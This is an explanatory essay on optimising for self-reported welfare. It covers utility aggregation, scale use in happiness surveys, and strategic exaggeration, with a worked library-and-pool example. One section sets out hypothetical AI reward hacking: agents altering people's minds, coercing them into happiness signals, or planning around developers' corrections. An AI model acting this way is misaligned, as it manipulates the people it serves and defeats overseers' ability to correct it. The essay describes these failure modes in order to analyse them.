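# Self-reported welfare as an objective: exaggeration, manipulation and the limits of the scale

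## What it means to learn values from self-reported welfare

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system infers what people want instead of pursuing a goal its designers wrote down in advance. The case for it is that such goals are hard to write down. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warns that mistakes in hand-coded values could have strong negative consequences, and compares learning values to the way children acquire theirs. LessWrong's *Value learning*, a reference page on a forum where alignment researchers publish, traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's machine considers many possible accounts of what is valuable and weights each by its probability. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) takes up a similar principle held by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the machine must start out uncertain about human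 values and then learns about them by watching what people do.

Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what people value, because somebody who watches videos until two in the morning may or may not be glad of it. Asking people is more direct. In the simplest version of value learning, the system asks each person to rate their satisfaction with an outcome as a number, adds up the numbers, and does whatever makes the total largest. A government can do the same without AI by surveying people and spending its budget to maximise the total.

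A report is the number a person gives for their own welfare, and the reporter is the person who gives it. The optimiser is the AI, government or institution that acts to raise the reports. It uses an aggregation rule, such as the sum, mean, median or minimum, to combine many reports into one score or decision. The intended goal is true welfare, meaning how well a person's life is actually going, which may differ from what they report. Nobody can measure true welfare directly, so the optimiser pursues the reports as a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

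Even an honest report can be a poor proxy for what people value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that surveys tend to blur: what people say when a system asks them, what is good for them personally, and what they think best after weighing everything, including other people. Their example is a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy one, and that answer could reflect their immediate welfare fairly well but be a bad guide to their considered judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the answers are only information about what we care about. That seems right, and an optimiser that simply maximises the answers does not take it into account.

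Companies already run partial versions of the scheme. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey of viewers in randomly chosen sessions on its short-video feed, which asks them to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. The answers cover a tiny share of what people watch, so Meta trains a small model to predict them for the rest. Videos with high predicted scores get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with low scores move down. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. This is good evidence that a system can change survey answers, but weaker evidence that viewers are better off, because the test measured success with much the same question that the model learned to predict. Google's *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*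 describes a similar approach, in which a recommender learns to maximise satisfaction, with survey ratings as the proxy.

These systems at least improve on counting clicks. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) notes that clicks and watch time are easy to measure but often work against wellbeing, and it calls for research into better approximations of what people value.

### Ana, Ben and the missing unit

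Suppose a town can afford a library or a pool but not both, and only two residents have a preference. Ana honestly reports that she would get 1 unit of welfare from the library and 0 from the pool, while Ben honestly reports 0 from the library and 3 from the pool. When the reports are added up, the pool wins by 3 to 1. If a unit is the same amount of welfare for both of them, this is the better outcome, since Ben gains more than Ana loses.

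In decision theory, a utility function is a set of numbers that represents a person's choices, including choices between gambles. The person chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying any such function U by a positive number a and adding any number b changes every gamble's expected utility to a times its old value plus b. The ranking of the gambles stays the same, so aU+b represents the same choices as U. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives the example of utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for three states of the world, which have the same content as utilities of −1, 1 and 5 because doubling each number and subtracting 1 turns the first set into the second. A person's choices therefore don't fix a zero or a unit. If Ana's numbers are multiplied by four, they still represent her choices,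 but the library now beats the pool by 4 to 3. To add her numbers to Ben's, the town needs a further assumption about how many of her units equal one of his, which can't be inferred from what either of them chooses.

The missing zero matters less than the missing unit, at least when we add up the reports. If we add 10 to both of Ana's original numbers, both totals rise by 10 and the pool still leads by 2. But the missing zero also matters if we use the minimum, judging each outcome by its lowest report. With the original numbers, the two options tie because each leaves somebody at 0. After the shift, Ben has the lowest number under both options, and the pool wins by 3 to 0.

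The best-known argument for adding people's utilities at all comes from the economist John Harsanyi. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out for the AI case, it assumes that every person and the AI obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that the people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers x to y whenever all the people do. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

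$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem gives a weighted sum but does not set the weights. Harsanyi thought they should be equal, but equal weights mean nothing until someone fixes the size of each person's unit. Karni and Weymark, in *Relative Utilitarianism*, recount a related objection, raised by Amartya Sen and later formalised by Weymark, that utilitarianism is only meaningful if comparisons between people are possible. Sen and Weymark also objected that Harsanyi never connected choice-based utility to well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends him against this second objection, arguing that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own that the utilities could fail to capture. Even if she is right, the town still has to decide how Ana's unit compares with Ben's.

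Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* that satisfaction surveys don't escape these problems just because everybody answers on the same scale. A move from 6 to 7 may be a bigger change for one person than for another, and the scale has no natural unit that would let us add the answers. How much this undermines the total depends on how people turn feelings into numbers, and on whether some common rescaling can remove the differences between them. In the example of the library and the pool, we simply assume that Ana's unit and Ben's are the same size.

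Choosing an aggregation rule is also a moral decision, though the habit of taking averages tends to hide this. Cooper and colleagues point out that using an average follows Jeremy Bentham, who cared about the total amount of good, rather than John Rawls, who cared about the position of the worst off. They asked 300 people in the UK to choose between different distributions of life satisfaction without knowing which place in the distribution would be theirs. A majority were averse to risk, and people were more averse to inequality across society than to risk in their own lives. An optimiser that maximises the average would therefore pursue a goal that most of these people did not choose.

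### Reports about the present and reports about options

The standard British question reads "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The town could ask Ana this a year after the pool opens. The example assumes that the town instead asks her beforehand how satisfied she would be with a library and how satisfied with a pool. Ana would then be forecasting her satisfaction rather than reporting it, and she could get the forecast wrong without any wish to mislead. Cooper and colleagues used both sorts of question in one survey. Participants rated their own lives and then guessed the satisfaction of five imaginary people, ranging from one who loved their job and had many friends to one who was lonely and too ill to work.

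There is a serious argument for asking people about an outcome after they have experienced it, because they then know more about it than someone who only judged the plan. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose AI agents that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores a proposed action before anyone has tried it, because an agent trained that way cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer to have people report whether the cake was tasty, how tired the exercise left them, or how much the headache hurts, and they suggest using people's "satisfaction level" to adjust the agent's reward, the signal it learns to maximise.

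But the timing affects who can interfere. When the town asks about options, it has not yet decided, and Ana can see what she would gain from a false answer. When it asks about the present, the optimiser has already acted, and it has had the chance to influence Ana as well as change the town. Each format is still open to the other kind of interference. If Ana answers the same survey every year, she may notice that low scores bring builders to her street. The two formats can also be combined. Meta asks viewers about a video they have just seen and uses the answers to predict how they would rate videos they have not seen, so a model turns reports about the present into reports about options.

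### Misstating the number and changing the person

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody makes it a target. It comes from a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure for control purposes. In his own account, reproduced in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he describes the line as a humorous throwaway. The economic turmoil of 1973–74 might have weakened many statistical relationships, but he found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. Others have since applied the idea well beyond central banking, including Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who extend it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* to any metric that people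 optimise so hard that further effort is useless or harmful.

Learning values from welfare reports can fail because people misstate their welfare or because the optimiser changes what they report.

If everyone reports honestly, Ana loses, but she can change the result by exaggerating how strongly she prefers the library. If she claims to prefer it by 4, the totals are 4 for the library and 3 for the pool, so the town builds the library. True welfare is then 2 units lower than it would have been with the pool.

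Economists call a rule strategyproof when no reporter can gain by misreporting. The sum is not strategyproof, and neither are some of the methods that developers have proposed for training AI. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study training in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns from their preferences. They prove that a single strategic participant can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their proof, one participant disagrees strongly with all the others and, much like Ana, overstates a preference, in this case about a feature that nobody cares about, herself included. This is enough to move the outcome toward what she wants.

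People have a reason to exaggerate when the strength of their reported preferences counts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when participants can misstate only the direction of a preference and not its intensity, the same kind of training converges to a strategyproof voting rule. If the town had asked only "library or pool?", Ana would have had no reason to lie. But the town would then have counted one vote each and would not have learned that Ben cared three times as much.

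These theorems show what a self-interested reporter could do, but we can't infer from them how many people would bother. Somebody rating videos has little reason to exaggerate if the ratings mainly affect their own feed. Ana is tempted to exaggerate because a single decision applies to both her and Ben.

Optimising for self-reported welfare can go wrong even when people report honestly. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* gives Dewey's example of an agent that is rewarded for human happiness and could alter human minds until they were happy with anything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) imagines an AI that notices that happy people smile and measures its success by the number of smiling faces. Armstrong's *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a simplified example in which an AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death, so it writes down whichever is easier for it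 to supply and then treats its own note as the answer.

David Silver has suggested that a system that responds to people's distress and happiness signals would change course once it started to upset them. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that such a system could score higher still by forcing or modifying people to give off more happiness signals and fewer distress signals. He presents no experiment, and his argument concerns agents much better at planning than those of the time. He grants that developers can, for now, switch off a misbehaving system and correct it. But he argues that this stops working once a system can anticipate the correction and plan around it, and Silver's proposal does not cover that case.

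In the town, building the pool gives the optimiser a total of 3 if everyone reports honestly. The total would rise to 8 if Ana reported 5 for the pool instead of 0. Threatening her might get her to report 5 falsely. Changing what she enjoys might also raise her report to 5, but because she would mean it, checks on her honesty would find nothing wrong and a strategyproof rule would not help. Free swimming lessons could have the same effect. All three methods would produce a total of 8, though few people would call the lessons manipulation.

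## How people turn a feeling into a number

The town can make the wrong choice even if everyone is honest and nobody has tampered with their tastes. Ana and Ben each have to turn their feelings about the library and the pool into a number. People usually do this without noticing the rule they use, which economists call a reporting function.

Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, compares people's scales to measuring sticks, which can be bent or of different lengths. A scale is linear if each step on it means the same amount, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big a change as going from 8 to 9. Scales are comparable if the numbers mean the same thing to different people and at different times, so that Ana's 7 stands for the same level of welfare as Ben's. We need both properties before we can add or average the answers at face value. If w is a person's true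 welfare and r is the report, a linear reporting function has the form

$$r = a + bw$$

where a moves all of the person's answers up or down and b is the number of points they report for each unit of welfare. Comparability requires everyone to have the same a and b. As with the missing zero earlier, a makes no difference to which project has the larger total, but b does.

Suppose Ana reports one point per unit of welfare, but Ben reports only a quarter of a point per unit because he reserves the ends of the scale for miracles and catastrophes. He then reports his gain of 3 units from the pool as 0.75 points, while Ana reports her gain of 1 unit from the library as 1 point, so the town builds the library. True welfare is 2 units lower than it would have been with the pool, the same loss as when Ana exaggerated.

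Plant points out that random differences of this sort do little harm in a large survey, because the people who squeeze their answers together and the people who spread them out roughly cancel out. Two residents are too few to rely on this. Bias can distort even a large survey, for example if people who like swimming tend to use the scale as Ben does.

People also differ in what they think they are rating. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) gave about 3,000 American adults a wellbeing question and then asked how much weight they had given to various parts of life, periods of time and other people. On average they put the most weight on themselves and the next most on their immediate family. If a parent's answer already reflects how her children are doing, adding it to the children's own answers counts them twice. People answered the standard questions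 about happiness and life satisfaction mostly with the present in mind, but they also considered some of the past. A question about happiness yesterday came much closer to capturing the present alone.

### Stretching the scale

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019), by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, is the best-known attack on averaging happiness scores. Bond and Lang argue that a comparison of averages can depend on the size of the steps between points on the scale, which we can't tell from people's answers.

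Suppose everyone on Mill Street answers 6, while on Hill Street half the residents answer 3 and half answer 8. Mill Street has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But if each step up to 6 is worth one unit of welfare and each step above 6 is worth two, an 8 stands for 10 units and Hill Street has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. The ranking reverses even though the answers are the same and a higher answer still means a happier person.

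Stretching can't reverse every comparison. It works here because Hill Street has more people at both the bottom and the top of the scale. If Hill Street had at least as many people as Mill Street at or below every number, no stretching could put it ahead. Bond and Lang reach a more sweeping conclusion partly because they also allow for differences between people who give the same answer. Two people who both say 10 may differ greatly in how happy they are, and if we put no limit on that difference, we can overturn almost any result.

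Most researchers still use methods that are appropriate only if the steps on the scale are equal. Fabian et al. (2024) cite a review of three top psychology journals in which every paper with this kind of data used such methods.

### Why people might use the scale the same way

Plant replies that Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used strongly stretched scales, but not that anyone does. He also argues that people wouldn't use such scales, because those who answer a survey usually want to be understood, as the philosopher Paul Grice held about conversation in general. They can't consult one another about what the numbers mean, so they have to guess how others will interpret them. The economist Thomas Schelling studied guesses like this by asking students where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was the information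 booth at Grand Central Station, at noon.

Plant thinks the obvious way for people to read a happiness scale is as equal steps between realistic limits, with 10 as the happiest a person could actually be. Someone who privately used a logarithmic scale, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, couldn't expect anyone to work out what they meant. If everyone settles on the obvious reading, their scales are linear and comparable. He thinks people pick up this convention along with the rest of their language, and doesn't claim that they reason it out when they see a questionnaire.

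This argument seems more convincing for equal steps than for shared limits. "The happiest a person could actually be" depends on which people you have in mind, and Plant accepts that a Dutchman and an Albanian may mean different heights by "very tall". He thinks feelings are different from height because the best and worst experiences, such as falling in love or losing someone, are much the same everywhere. The argument also relies on people wanting to be understood, which we can't assume once their answers decide what the town builds.

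Another defence is that the answers predict what people do. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald admit that the numbers are made up. But their 2022 study, as summarised in Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), found that people's satisfaction with things like their job or housing predicts whether they later leave, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. Such a regular pattern would be odd if the numbers meant nothing. It doesn't quite prove that the steps on the scale are equal, since an uneven scale and a curved relationship between feeling and leaving could cancel out.

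With height, we can check the reporting function directly. Plant describes an earlier experiment in which Oswald asked people to mark how tall they were on a line from "very short" to "very tall" and compared the marks with their measured height. The correlation was 0.8 and the relationship was effectively linear. This is encouraging, though people are much more used to seeing height measured than happiness.

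### How unequal the steps are

Kaiser and Lepinteur have since tested life satisfaction itself. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in the UK and the US to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and then to move sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them. The sliders started in random positions, so that people who left them in place would not appear to have chosen equal steps. The researchers measured how uneven each person's spacing was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means equal steps, and a score of 1 means that a single step takes up the whole scale.

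The average was 0.174 among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, after corrections for low effort and for the about 36% who said they had meant the steps to be equal. Few people scored above 0.5. Other methods, including comparing people's ratings of their height with their actual height, mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

So the steps are not equal, but for most people they are close to equal. To find out whether this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. If they allowed any amount of stretching, about 60% of the estimates could change sign. With the amount that people typically show, 25% could, including almost none of the papers' main findings that were statistically significant to begin with. Mill Street's lead is much more fragile, because a score of just under 0.05 on the same measure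 is enough to eliminate it.

This is fairly reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people less satisfied, but less so for a town that maximises the sum of reports. Every time the town acts, it has to compare the sizes of different effects, such as those of spending on jobs and spending on something else. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that these relative sizes are much more sensitive to the spacing. In American survey data with a median income of $54,000, the extra income that would make up for being unemployed is about $226,000 a year if the steps are equal. With a plausible amount of stretching, it could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

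Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that some respondents, particularly those with little education, simplify the scale to a few answers such as the lowest, middle and highest. This can even rank people in the wrong order. Someone who would answer 7 on the full scale might round it to 5, and then appear less satisfied than a neighbour who answers 6. *The '10-Excess' Phenomenon* looks at countries where more people answer 10 than 9, and concludes that at least part of the excess is measurement bias.

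Even if the steps on the scale were equal, we would still have to decide what the optimiser should maximise. Cooper and colleagues argue that defenders of linear scales confuse how people perceive the steps with how much they value them. Ana may agree that 3 to 4 is the same distance as 8 to 9 and still think that moving somebody from 3 to 4 matters more.

### Whether my 7 is your 7

Researchers can test whether people's ratings are comparable by having everyone rate the same life. They write a short description of an imaginary person, called a vignette, and ask how satisfied that person is. Plant quotes one about John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems who gets regular visits from his children and grandchildren and has enough money to get by but none for extras. If everyone imagines John's life in the same way, differences in their ratings must come from how they use the scale, and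 researchers can correct for them.

When one team used vignettes to correct scores from several European countries, Denmark fell from first place to third, but the average country moved by only about 0.2 on a five-point scale. Another study used vignettes to compare men and women worldwide. Women had reported higher satisfaction than men, 2.95 against 2.93, and the correction lowered their score to 2.91. Plant reasonably takes this as a sign that scale use doesn't differ enormously between groups. But the second correction put men ahead of women, and a town choosing between two similar projects may well face a gap that small.

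It isn't clear that the vignettes measure how people use the scale, either. About 30% of Germans thought John, a widower with grandchildren, was satisfied or very satisfied, while 20% thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Even if they all understood the answers the same way, they may have disagreed about how much grandchildren make up for losing a wife.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to avoid this by adding calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everybody. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences in how people used the scale. These differences were correlated with demographics, which makes them less likely to cancel out. Kaiser and Lepinteur, by contrast, found that how uneven people's steps were had little to do with who they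 were. In Plant's terms, the bends in the sticks (the uneven steps) may be mostly noise, while the sticks' lengths and starting points vary between groups.

The correction uses two numbers for each person, which Benjamin and colleagues call a shifter and a stretcher. The shifter describes where someone centres their answers and the stretcher describes how widely they spread them, much like a and b in the formula above. Suppose the town asks Ana and Ben two calibration questions. Ana answers 3 and 7, which are four points apart, and Ben answers 5 and 6, which are one point apart. The town therefore multiplies Ben's reported gain of 0.75 by four, recovers the true gain of 3, and builds the pool. This works if Ben compresses his ratings of his feelings in the same way as his calibration answers, and if he answers the calibration questions as honestly as the rest.

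### When the meaning of 10 changes

The same person may also use the scale differently from one year to the next. Plant imagines a man called Sam who says he is 8 out of 10, has an accident, and two years later says 8 again. Sam may have adapted, in which case he is as happy as before and his score is right. Or he may be less happy but still say 8 because he has lowered his idea of what a 10 is. Researchers call this rescaling, and it would keep the loss from showing in his score.

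If people's aspirations rise, their welfare can improve without their scores changing. One common survey question, which Hadley Cantril published in 1965, asks people to place themselves on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life at the bottom to "the best possible life for you" at the top. Suppose that in 1955 the worst possible life is worth 0 units of welfare and the best is worth 100. A woman whose life is worth 70 answers 7. By 2005, better medicine and cheaper travel have raised the best possible life to 140, and her granddaughter, whose life is worth 98, also answers 7. An optimiser that used ladder scores to measure welfare would miss this gain of 28 units.

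A shifting scale may explain the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average happiness in a country stays flat over the long run even as the economy grows. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026), Prati and Senik suggest that this is what we should expect from a bounded scale whose top shifts. They estimate the shift using archival American surveys that asked people to rate both their past and present lives. If people in 1960 rated their lives at 7 on average, but people in 1965 rated their 1960 lives at 6, one explanation is that the scale moved by a point in between. After correcting for this, Prati and Senik find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, about in line with GDP, health and education.

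The obvious worry is that people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was, which would look just like rescaling. Plant doubts that rescaling is large, partly because of an earlier study by the same two researchers. They showed members of a long-running German survey nine simple graphs and asked which best matched how their satisfaction had changed over the years. The graphs people chose roughly matched the answers they had given at the time. Plant thinks the most likely explanation is that people remember fairly well and haven't changed their scales much.

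He also describes a study in which Kaiser checked whether the change in people's reports since last year matched what they said about whether life had got better or worse. About 6,000 of 75,000 people contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that life had improved while giving a lower number. Even when Kaiser assumed the worst case, that all of these contradictions came from rescaling, none of the factors he examined, such as income and unemployment, changed from good to bad or the reverse.

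These findings may be compatible with Prati and Senik's. If the top of the ladder moved enough to lower everyone's answer by 0.04 points a year, the change would be too small to notice from one year to the next, but it would add up to 2 points over fifty years. Satisfaction scores would then be a decent guide to what helps people this year, but a poor one to whether a country is better off than it was two generations ago.

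### Answers with no upper limit

On a scale that stops at 10, someone who has already answered 10 cannot report being happier. Tanaka, Yamada and colleagues (2016), in *Overstatement in happiness reporting with ordinal, bounded scale*, compared a bounded scale with one that had no upper limit. Thirty volunteers in a brain scanner saw sums of money between 0 and 10,000 yen and rated how happy each would make them, in some trials from 1 to 9 and in others with any whole number from zero up. The researchers call the first scale ordinal, meaning that its numbers only show order, and the second cardinal, meaning that the differences between its numbers also have a size.

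To compare the bounded and open-ended scales, Tanaka and colleagues threw out extreme answers and rescaled each person's remaining answers to run from 1 to 9. For the same sum, people then tended to report more happiness on the bounded scale, though not over the whole range of prizes. The difference between the two curves was statistically significant (t = 4.85, p = 0.00003), but the paper gives no average gap in points. Reported happiness rose in a straight line with the money on the open-ended scale, but rose quickly at first and then levelled off on the bounded scale.

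The experiment can't show which scale is right, although the title calls this effect overstatement. After rescaling, answers of 10, 20 and 100 for three prizes on the open-ended scale become 1, 1.9 and 9, while answers of 2, 5 and 8 on the bounded scale become 1, 5 and 9. The middle prize looks much better on the bounded scale, either because that scale inflates its rating or because one big number on the open-ended scale pushes its rating down. The volunteers also gave higher ratings on the bounded scale when they judged how much of a black-and-white mosaic was white, so at least part of the effect seems to be about numbers in general and not about happiness.

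The scans showed more activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward, when people used the bounded scale, but only in the happiness task. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people may actually have felt happier, or may just have been comparing their answers more with earlier ones.

The experiment shows that changing the format can change honest answers. It provides no evidence about incentives, because the volunteers had nothing to gain by overstating their happiness. They got a fixed fee plus a prize that they drew by lot from the sums they had seen.

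Research on mock juries shows more clearly what can go wrong with open-ended answers. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. People largely agreed when they rated, on bounded scales, how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severely the court should punish it. They agreed much less about how many dollars the defendant should pay in punitive damages. The researchers attribute this to the dollar scale having no upper limit and to nobody having told the jurors what a typical case was worth, so each juror had to invent a conversion from outrage to money.

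Averaging doesn't fix this very well. Suppose ten jurors are equally outraged, and nine of them write down $100,000 while the tenth writes down $10 million. The average is $1.09 million, more than ten times what nine of the jurors wanted.

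## Why exaggeration has no stopping point on an unbounded scale

The juror who wrote down $10 million was no angrier than the other nine, and may not have known how much the answer would move the average. In a 1907 paper, according to Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, the statistician Francis Galton used a jury's assessment of damages as an example of how misleading an average can be. The book's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his complaint that the average gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

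A crank has a particular number in mind, but someone who exaggerates on purpose will switch to a larger one whenever that works better, and an unbounded scale always has a larger one.

### The argument

We need five assumptions:

1. The town builds whichever project has the larger total of reports.
2. People may answer with any number.
3. They disagree about which project they want.
4. They care which project the town builds.
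5. A false answer costs them nothing.

Ana truly prefers the library by 1 and Ben truly prefers the pool by 3. As before, Ana can win by claiming 4. But Ben can then claim 5, Ana can claim 6, and so on, because whoever is losing can always win by claiming more than the other. If they claim the same amount and the town tosses a coin, either can win outright by claiming slightly more.

Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Ana and Ben have no equilibrium, because whatever numbers they report, at least one of them could do better by changing theirs. This is still true if they choose their numbers at random. Whatever random method Ben uses, Ana can name a number large enough to win 99% of the time, and Ben can do the same to her. In an equilibrium, each would therefore have to win at least 99% of the time, which is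 impossible.

Ben cares three times as much as Ana, but the argument would work just as well if he cared a thousand times as much, or hardly at all. In an auction, people stop bidding when the price reaches what the thing is worth to them. Ana and Ben don't have to pay the numbers they report, so they have no such reason to stop. The town learns which project each of them prefers, which a vote would also have shown, but nothing reliable about how strongly they prefer it.

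Having more residents doesn't solve the problem either. If 10,000 people each prefer the pool by 1 and report this honestly, Ana can still get the library by claiming to prefer it by 10,001. Her neighbours can exceed her claim only by exaggerating too, and then she can raise it again.

### Ana and Ben share a pool

Many decisions are about how much of something to provide. Suppose the town has built the pool and has to decide what share of its opening hours to reserve for swimming lengths. Ana wants 0.3 and Ben wants 0.7. If each loses welfare in proportion to the square of the distance between the share they want and the share they get, total welfare is highest at the mean, 0.5. The town therefore asks both what share they want and uses the mean of their answers.

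Call Ana's report a and Ben's report b. Ana gets exactly what she wants if (a + b)/2 = 0.3, so her best report is a = 0.6 − b. By the same reasoning, Ben's best report is b = 1.4 − a. They can't both be giving their best report, because a + b would have to equal 0.6 and 1.4 at the same time. If they start out honest and take turns to revise, their reports move further and further apart:

| | Ana's report | Ben's report | Share the town sets |
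|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Ana revises | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ben revises | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Ana revises | −0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Ben revises | −0.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Nobody can reserve −0.9 of the opening hours, but the mean is a sensible share at every stage. After Ana's first move, each revision is 0.8, twice the gap between the shares the two of them want. If they wanted 0.49 and 0.51, each revision would be only 0.04, but they would still never stop revising.

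*Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) splits this kind of misreporting into two parts. People exaggerate to pull the average towards what they want, and they counter-exaggerate to cancel out other people's exaggeration. In his first revision, Ben adds 0.4 that he would have added even if Ana had been honest, and another 0.4 to cancel out her exaggeration.

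Their model is more complicated than the pool example. Each person has private information, like members of a hiring committee who have separately looked into a candidate's research and teaching. Everyone knows the others' biases but not what they have found. The result is still an endless "tug-of-war" unless reports have a limit at one end or both.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, offer another way to see why the process doesn't settle. They use a potential function, which is a single quantity that falls whenever somebody changes their report to their own advantage. For Ana and Ben it is

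$$\phi(a,b) = \left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 - 0.3a - 0.7b$$

Each time Ana or Ben revises, φ falls by the squared distance between the current share and the share that person wants. Ana's first revision lowers it by 0.04, and every later revision lowers it by 0.16. The process could stop only at the minimum of φ, but φ has no minimum. If Ana reports 0.5 − k and Ben reports 0.5 + k, the mean stays at 0.5 while φ equals −0.25 − 0.4k, which falls without limit as k grows. Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in their version of the game, but they assume limits on what people can report.

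They also point out that people can keep exaggerating without knowing what anyone else really wants. Ana only needs to see Ben's latest report. If the town repeated its survey every month and published the answers, it might see them follow the pattern in the table above.

### Which lies are worth telling

Some inflated answers do no harm. As the earlier arithmetic showed, Ana gains nothing by adding 10 to both of her numbers, but she gets the library if she multiplies them by four.

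Let U(x) stand for a person's honest number for option x. If person i reports a + bU(x), with their own a and b, the total for each option is

$$\sum_i a_i + \sum_i b_iU_i(x)$$

The first sum is the same for every option, so only the b's can change which option wins. They act like the weights in Harsanyi's formula, and on an unbounded scale each person can choose their own weight.

Someone who answers "a million" for every option has no influence, because influence comes from the gaps between a person's answers. The most useful lie is also hard to catch. Ana can multiply all her answers by the same number without pretending to like anything she dislikes or changing how her preferences compare with one another. The new numbers represent the same choices as the old ones, so nothing she does will contradict her exaggerated answers.

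Adding a constant is harmless only if Ana adds it to every answer the town compares. If the town asks how satisfied she is now, builds something, and asks again a year later, she can exaggerate the improvement by giving a low answer the first time. For the opening hours, she reports the share she wants rather than her satisfaction with each possible share, so any change to her report moves the result.

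Ana may want to tell a different lie under a different aggregation rule. Suppose the town judges each project by its lowest report. With honest answers, the two projects tie at 0. Ana gains nothing by exaggerating how much she likes the library, because Ben's 0 is still the lowest report for it. But if she subtracts 5 from both of her answers, she reports −4 for the library and −5 for the pool. These are now the lowest reports for both projects, so the town builds the library. Ben can then subtract 10 from both of his answers, reporting −10 for the library and −7 for the pool, and the town switches to the pool. Without a floor on the scale, this race has no end either, with each of them claiming to be more miserable than the other.

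Less extreme rules that favour the worse off create a similar temptation. Suppose the town allows only reports of zero or more and adds up their square roots, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less. Moving from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, while moving from 99 to 100 adds about 0.05. Ana does best by claiming that her life is terrible and that the library would transform it.

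"Inflation" is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because people inflate their answers if the optimiser rewards high numbers and deflate them if it prioritises whoever reports the lowest. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) describes a commercial example. The clothing retailer Zara predicts demand at each of its shops partly from figures that the shops supply. Popular items are scarce, so managers have a reason to misreport to get more of them, and Hossain and Shah cite substantial evidence that such misreporting is widespread. They don't say how much managers distort the figures, but presumably a manager who wants more stock overstates demand.

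### Does one answer matter?

On a bounded scale, people probably have little reason to lie in a survey of thousands. If 10,000 people answer from 0 to 10, Ana can move the mean by at most 0.001, which would matter only if the decision were very close.

On an unbounded scale she can move the mean as far as she likes. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give a general formula for the best report when the outcome is a weighted average. If a person wants the outcome t, has weight w, and everyone else's weighted reports add up to S, the best report is

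$$r = \frac{t - S}{w}$$

They apply the formula to votes between 0 and 1, so a person whose best report falls outside that range must report the nearer end instead. Without limits, the formula gives everyone's best report. In a town of 10,000 people with equal weights, w is 1/10,000, so Ana has to change her report by 10,000 to move the mean by 1, which only requires typing a few extra digits. Li and colleagues find that people exaggerate more when they have less influence, which is roughly the opposite of what the objection predicts.

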